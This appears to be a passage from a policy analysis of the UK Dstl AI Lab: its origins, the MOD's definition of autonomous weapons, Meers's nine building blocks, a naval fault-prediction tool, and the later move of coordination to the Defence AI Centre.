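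Copying the American rules would not have worked either. Their $15 million threshold for central oversight was about £11 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than half of Dstl's AI total, so hardly any British research project would have reached it. A British version would have had to set a much lower threshold or rely on shared data and standards.

The clearest difference is in the instructions each side received. Deasy had a written order, a deadline and a defined set of projects. Williamson may have given Dstl similar instructions privately, but none are in the public record. The two bodies also had different origins. GovAI recounts that in October 2016 the US board had recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research. The board's members may well have repeated the idea to the MOD before or during the May meeting, but no published evidence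 shows that they did.

### Autonomous weapons and the silence on ethics

The versions of the release differ on what Williamson said. On GOV.UK, he hopes the meeting will encourage new capabilities in everything from AI and "autonomous vehicles" to cyber and robotics. Dstl's copy, which WiredGov carried, has "autonomous weapons" instead.

The MOD probably changed the wording after releasing the first version. Dstl's copy also wrongly states that the advisory panel had already published its findings. The MOD published them only in November, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Innovation Advisory Panel Report 2018 and the official response* (2018). The GOV.UK text correctly states that the panel had completed its review. Defence Online's article of 25 May has "weapons" in the quotation but follows the GOV.UK wording on the panel, which suggests that the MOD corrected the sentence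 about the panel first and the quotation later. The GOV.UK page lists no edits. It is unclear whether Williamson misspoke, a drafter made a mistake, or someone decided to change an accurate quotation.

The word mattered because the government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee had criticised that position five weeks before the launch, in its report of 16 April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The MOD defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which the committee called "clearly out of step" with most other governments' definitions. The committee asked the government to convene military and AI experts and agree a new definition within eight months.

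The dispute affects which weapons count as autonomous. Under the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Burt used, a drone that searches an area and fires at any vehicle matching a stored pattern is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Under the MOD's definition it isn't one, because it doesn't understand what its commander wants. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, pointed out that a promise not to build machines that may never be possible does not restrict weapons that can be built.

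The government replied on 28 June that the MOD had "no plans to change the definition" and that UN talks had yet to agree on one. The lack of an international agreement meant the UK had no shared definition to adopt, but it did not oblige the MOD to keep one so different from everyone else's. Article 36 itself thought it "probably prudent" not to rush into a new definition, and wanted the UK to spell out what human control an attack requires. The argument was still going years later, when another Lords committee complained that the UK lacked a working definition, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*.

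The MOD's May 2018 announcement of the Lab did not mention ethics, safety, testing or human control, although it listed autonomous vehicles and aids to command among the Lab's subjects. A short press release is a poor guide to an organisation's thinking, and there is evidence that officials were working on these issues. In the same month the MOD issued a concept note on how people and machines should work together. Article 36 found a "subtle" move in the note's annex towards treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which would make it possible to discuss which tasks a machine may do alone. By 2020 Meers was featuring ethics and safety prominently in his talks about the Lab's work. Still, the MOD could easily have included a sentence on human control in the announcement, and the Lords had just given it a reason to do so.

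Burt's report for Drone Wars UK, published that November, was the most detailed criticism of the period. He argued that Dstl was funding the components of armed autonomous drones, regardless of official policy. Among other examples, he cited a Dstl research programme, begun in 2013, in which a high-flying drone could identify a target and hand it over to a smaller drone to follow. The programme also included a planning system that would let one operator run four drone missions at once.

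These examples show that Dstl was paying for technology that a weapon could use, but not that anyone planned to let a weapon fire without a human decision. The same software would also help an unarmed drone follow a smuggler's boat. Burt makes a stronger case for disclosure. He had to piece together his survey from freedom-of-information requests, scattered web pages and a Dstl informant, and warned that he had probably missed much more. He recommended that the government publish a yearly report on the military autonomy and AI research it funded.

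## How the Lab worked and whether it met its aims

Steven Meers, who was head of the AI Lab by April 2019, had started his defence career analysing sonar data from submarines. The Lab's public work under him was mostly explaining AI to the rest of defence and bringing people together to discuss it.

The Lab's main event was AI Fest, a conference that Dstl scheduled for 5 June 2019 in Basingstoke. Dstl expected more than 400 people, including military users, the officials who plan new equipment and the staff who buy it. Inviting all these groups was a sensible way to speed up adoption, since scientists, users and buyers rarely have the same priorities. The morning talks, for government only, were to cover real cases and the difficulty of getting AI into operational use. Suppliers would show their products over lunch, and the afternoon would split into eight smaller groups. During the pandemic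 the Lab held the event online. Dstl counted more than 1,700 attendees from over 300 organisations and 76 technical talks, but these figures don't show whether anyone bought or used anything as a result.

In July 2019 the Lab's data scientists published *AI, data science and machine learning*, a short introduction for colleagues in the MOD and beyond. Dstl calls these guides "biscuit books" because readers can dip into them. This one was mainly about machine learning, and later ones covered subjects such as checking that autonomous systems are safe. The first book was needed because people in defence did not agree on what AI was. In a 2022 podcast, Wavell Room's *A Soldier, a Sailor and a Scientist*, Meers argued that a system that does not learn is not intelligent. His example was a rule-following factory robot, which the MOD's 2019 definition of AI could have included.

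The Lab also supported a community of AI specialists inside Dstl. Such a community can share advice at little cost, but it can't fund a shared set of labelled images. Meers's position had a similar limit. According to the University of Southampton's *Professor Steven Meers, Dstl, in conversation with Professor Dame Wendy Hall* (2021), he was responsible for an AI and data science strategy across a business of about 4,000 people. But he belonged to Cyber and Information Systems, one of Dstl's five divisions, and no public document shows that he had authority over projects in the other four.

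### AI gets a capability area of its own

The accounts in Dstl's annual reports do not show the size of the Lab because they have no line for a group of projects with several customers. Gary Aitkenhead, the chief executive, did not mention the Lab in his opening statements to the reports for 2017/18, 2018/19 or 2019/20. He signed the first statement six weeks after the Lab's launch, and it does mention the new corporate strategy that Dstl launched in the same month as the Lab.

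At the launch, the MOD forecast that Dstl's £20 million of AI research would "grow significantly". The accounts show that Dstl's income from the core research programme rose by 11 per cent in the year to March 2019, from £312 million to £346 million, as defence science in general recovered from a lean period. AI research could therefore have grown by about £2 million without any contribution from the Lab.

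A more important change came in 2019, when Dstl replaced its nine capability areas with 22. According to Dstl's *Annual Report and Accounts 2019/2020* (2020), "AI & Data Science" was one of them, and Dstl was drawing up a technology plan for each area to guide its investments and partnerships. This partly fixed the problem with the old structure, in which AI belonged to every area and nobody had to report on its health. The Lab already had a community, and Dstl now wanted all 22 areas to act as communities of practice where specialists could develop their careers.

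AI would quite likely have got its own area without the Lab, since space, advanced materials and several other subjects got theirs at the same time. The new structure also divided up the subjects that the MOD had announced for the Lab. Robotics and autonomous systems became a separate area, cyber kept its existing area, and tools for commanders and intelligence analysts fell largely under information systems.

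### The AI paradox

Meers gave his fullest public account of the Lab's thinking in a July 2020 talk. He described an "AI paradox" in which it is "deceptively easy" to launch a pilot that gets impressive results, but "fiendishly hard" to deliver the same thing across a large organisation. A pilot can run on one cleaned-up set of data, with an enthusiastic unit and the developers in the room, while a system for the whole Army needs a steady supply of data, a secure network, trained users, evidence that it is safe and a budget for repairs.

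Meers responded with a framework of nine "building blocks". He called it socio-technical, meaning it treats the people and rules around software as part of the design problem.

| Building block | What a project has to deal with |
|---|---|
| Data | Quality, sensitivity, bias and the right to use it |
| Algorithms | Choice of method, robustness and limits of performance |
| Platform | Where the software runs, technical standards and security |
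| Integration | Fit with other systems and with the people who operate it |
| Expertise | Recruiting, training and keeping qualified staff |
| Enterprise | Finance, purchasing, military doctrine and support in service |
| Consent | Law, ethics, policy and public opinion |
| Confidence | Safety, trustworthiness and explainability |
| Advantage | Users' needs, costs and benefits, and the threat |

Algorithms are only one of the nine blocks. The Kaggle competition of 2016–17 had tested little else, since Dstl supplied the data and nobody had to fit the winning software into an analyst's daily work. Meers came to emphasise data most, and in the Wavell Room podcast he estimated that it had made up 80 per cent of every AI project he had worked on.

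The framework is a good checklist, and a team that went through it early would probably avoid some nasty surprises. But strength in one block does not make up for weakness in another. A project with excellent algorithms will still fail if it has no money for support in service, and someone else usually controls that money. People outside Dstl make almost all the decisions in the "enterprise" block. The MOD had identified much the same obstacles in its 2017 science strategy, so the Lab's contribution was to turn a general complaint into a list that a project manager could use.

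According to Meers, scientists, research planners, policy makers, programme managers and military desk officers were already using the blocks, supported by best-practice guides. He also asked his audience for outside validation of the approach. The natural test would be whether projects that used the framework reached service more often than those that didn't, but no such comparison appears to be public.

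### The fault-prediction tool on HMS Defender

One of Meers's examples was a tool that had reached a warship, the Type 45 destroyer HMS Defender. It was meant to warn the ship's engineers of a failing part in time for them to replace it.

The company decisionLab had developed the software for civil aviation. It entered the first competition run by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), and in October 2017 it was one of two companies to reach the second phase. According to DASA's *Pre-emptive strikes on military equipment faults*, decisionLab received £524,651 from DASA. DASA also reported that the Royal Navy contributed £150,000 to adapt the software for ships.

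The tool receives readings from more than 4,500 sensors around the ship through the data platform of the Navy's Programme Nelson. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order and keeps a running summary of earlier ones. From this it forecasts each sensor's next reading and flags readings that look abnormal. It also combines the evidence into a health score for each system. Engineers can then enter the system's true condition, and the model learns from the correction.

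If a pump that normally runs at 70°C at a certain engine speed gradually warmed to 78°C, the tool would flag it, but the cause could be a worn bearing or a faulty thermometer. Someone would still have to inspect the pump, which is why the engineers' corrections matter so much.

In July 2018 decisionLab was training the network on 1.8 billion lines of data. A Type 45 can produce 10 million lines a day, so this equals about 180 days of one ship at full output. A well-maintained pump might not fail once in that time, so the software would have few breakdowns to learn from. That is probably a good reason to have it learn what normal running looks like.

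False alarms are the other difficulty. If each of 4,500 sensors caused one false alarm a year, the crew would deal with about twelve a day and would soon start ignoring them. Neither DASA nor Meers published the number of false alarms, the number of faults the tool caught or the hours of maintenance it saved. DASA suggested that the tool could save the MOD millions of pounds, but no published trial result supported this.

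DASA expected a trial on HMS Diamond in the summer of 2018. By January 2019 the tool was on HMS Defender "for trials". Eighteen months later Meers still named only Defender. The benefits Meers listed were real, but they were those of a pilot: lower risk for future ships and proof that the Navy could put an outside firm's software on a warship.

During a NATO exercise off Scotland in 2021, HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster tested two AI programs, Startle and Sycoiea, against a supersonic missile threat. The government's press release was titled *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. Read literally, the title implies that nobody had used the Defender tool at sea, though more likely the press office had forgotten about it or was thinking only of combat. But a tool that engineers used every day across the destroyer fleet would have been hard to forget, so the title is some evidence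 that the Defender tool was not used that widely.

The Navy also looked at predictive maintenance for helicopters, either later or at around the same time. The Accelerated Capability Environment's undated case study, *Proving the value of the Royal Navy's AI roadmap*, describes a four-week study of whether AI could help engineers check helicopter oil for metal debris. The study found "clear potential" and recommended next steps. This suggests that the Navy had no general-purpose system it could simply extend. It doesn't show that the Defender tool failed, because helicopter gearboxes are too different from ships.

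The Lab deserves little credit or blame for this. The second phase of funding came seven months before Williamson announced the Lab, and neither of DASA's articles mentions the Lab. Meers listed Dstl as one of four partners in the work, so the Lab's staff may well have given useful technical advice. The Navy would have decided whether to put the tool on every destroyer, and would have paid for it.

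### Coordination moves to the Defence AI Centre

In its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the MOD acknowledged that AI in defence had no single overall owner. This fits poorly with the announcement four years earlier of a "single flagship" for AI in defence. A new body, the Defence AI Centre, began operating that summer with the job of connecting AI work across the ministry.

Dstl leads the centre jointly with the MOD's digital organisation and a group within the MOD's equipment-buying organisation that explores future capabilities. According to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022), the centre was to champion AI, provide common services and expertise to teams that wanted to adopt it, and develop and scale up its own projects. In May 2022 it held a "show and tell" where teams compared projects on uncrewed ground vehicles, language processing and drones that could approach a target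 more covertly.

This is recognisably what the Lab had been doing, with a wider membership. Meers said in the podcast that the centre would build a community, share good practice and solve common problems once for everybody, rather than bring all of defence's AI work into one building. When one of the presenters complained of teams developing AI in isolation, perhaps getting different answers from the same data, Meers replied that the centre existed to deal with that problem.

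AI work across defence was still poorly connected in 2022. The Lab's job probably never extended beyond Dstl in practice, because it had no published power over the Navy's projects or anyone else's. If its job had been to coordinate all AI work across defence, it had failed. Its people and habits carried over to the centre. Meers led Dstl's contribution to the centre and, according to RAi UK's *Professor Steven Meers*, became its head of research and experimentation.

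Even within Dstl, the evidence for coordination consists of conferences, guides and a community. These probably helped people find each other, but there is no published case of two projects sharing data or software because of the Lab, which would be much stronger evidence.

In the same summer, Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) announced a joint centre for basic research with the Alan Turing Institute, paid for by the Chief Scientific Adviser. The centre's subjects included AI for war games, the limits of AI models, ethics, and ways to train software without vast amounts of data. The last of these would have been useful for tasks such as finding cars with only 25 training images. Dstl expected the centre to create five to eight academic posts at first, so it was a small addition to the field.

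The University of Exeter was already leading another new centre, for research on defence data, and Dstl opened an AI unit in Newcastle during 2022. Each gave defence access to people it might not otherwise have reached, but more organisations then had to keep in touch with one another. Dstl did not mention the AI Lab when it announced the Turing centre.

### What happened to the name

The latest dated use of Meers's title as Head of AI Lab appears to be from May 2021. By July 2022 he was Dstl's technical strategy lead for AI and data science, a title that matches the capability area created in 2019. He had the same role in March 2023, and *Professor Steve Meers*, a speaker biography for the DSEI defence exhibition in September 2025, also lists it.

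In June 2024 Dstl's web page on AI still referred to "our flagship AI Lab". By January 2026 Dstl had replaced this with "our flagship AI science and technology programme", which carries out defence research and builds communities of practice. The page's list of updates mentions new videos and case studies but not this change, and Dstl does not seem to have explained it anywhere.

The most likely reason is that there was little left for the name to describe. Dstl had a capability area for AI, the Defence AI Centre had taken on the wider coordinating role, and Meers had a different title. An editor could also have made the change while tidying the page. Either way, "programme" is probably the more accurate word.

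### Trials and routine use

The January 2026 page is also a fair sample of the AI work that Dstl was willing to show the public, and most of it had reached trials. Dstl and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had tested a shared set of AI tools in two exercises. Australia, Britain and the United States had tested drones that help an operator find and destroy targets on the ground, and had attacked their own robotic vehicles to see how well the vehicles withstood it. The page also included the 2021 missile trial at sea, which Dstl called the result of almost ten years of research.

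On Exercise Spring Storm, soldiers from an armoured brigade used a prototype that analyses terrain and helps a headquarters compare plans. Dstl staff watched how they used it and what made them trust it. The Lab had been encouraging this kind of contact between scientists and users, and it should improve later versions. Dstl described the prototype as "one of the first steps" towards command at machine speed.

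The clearest example of adoption on the page is SAPIENT, which was already five years old when Williamson announced the Lab.

Dstl's use of AI in intelligence work may be more advanced than the public examples suggest. In the podcast, Meers described Spotter, a system that a Dstl team had developed at RAF Wyton, where military analysts receive far more satellite images than they can examine. Spotter uses neural networks to detect objects and help decide which images analysts should look at first. This is close to the problem Dstl had set on Kaggle, although nobody has published a link between the two. Meers did not give Spotter's accuracy or say how many analysts relied on it. If analysts were using it daily, that would be stronger evidence of the value of Dstl's AI work than any of the exercises, but Dstl would have good reason to keep it secret.

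Meers expected adoption to be slow. He compared it to the gradual arrival of automatic braking and lane-keeping in cars, and thought some of the more ambitious military uses might take 10 or 15 years. On that timescale, a shortage of finished systems by 2026 would not be surprising, whether or not the Lab had succeeded.

The speed of adoption is also hard to judge, because the MOD does not appear to have published a count of AI tools in routine use for 2018 or any later year. Working out the Lab's share of any improvement would require both that count and a record of which projects the Lab helped and how.
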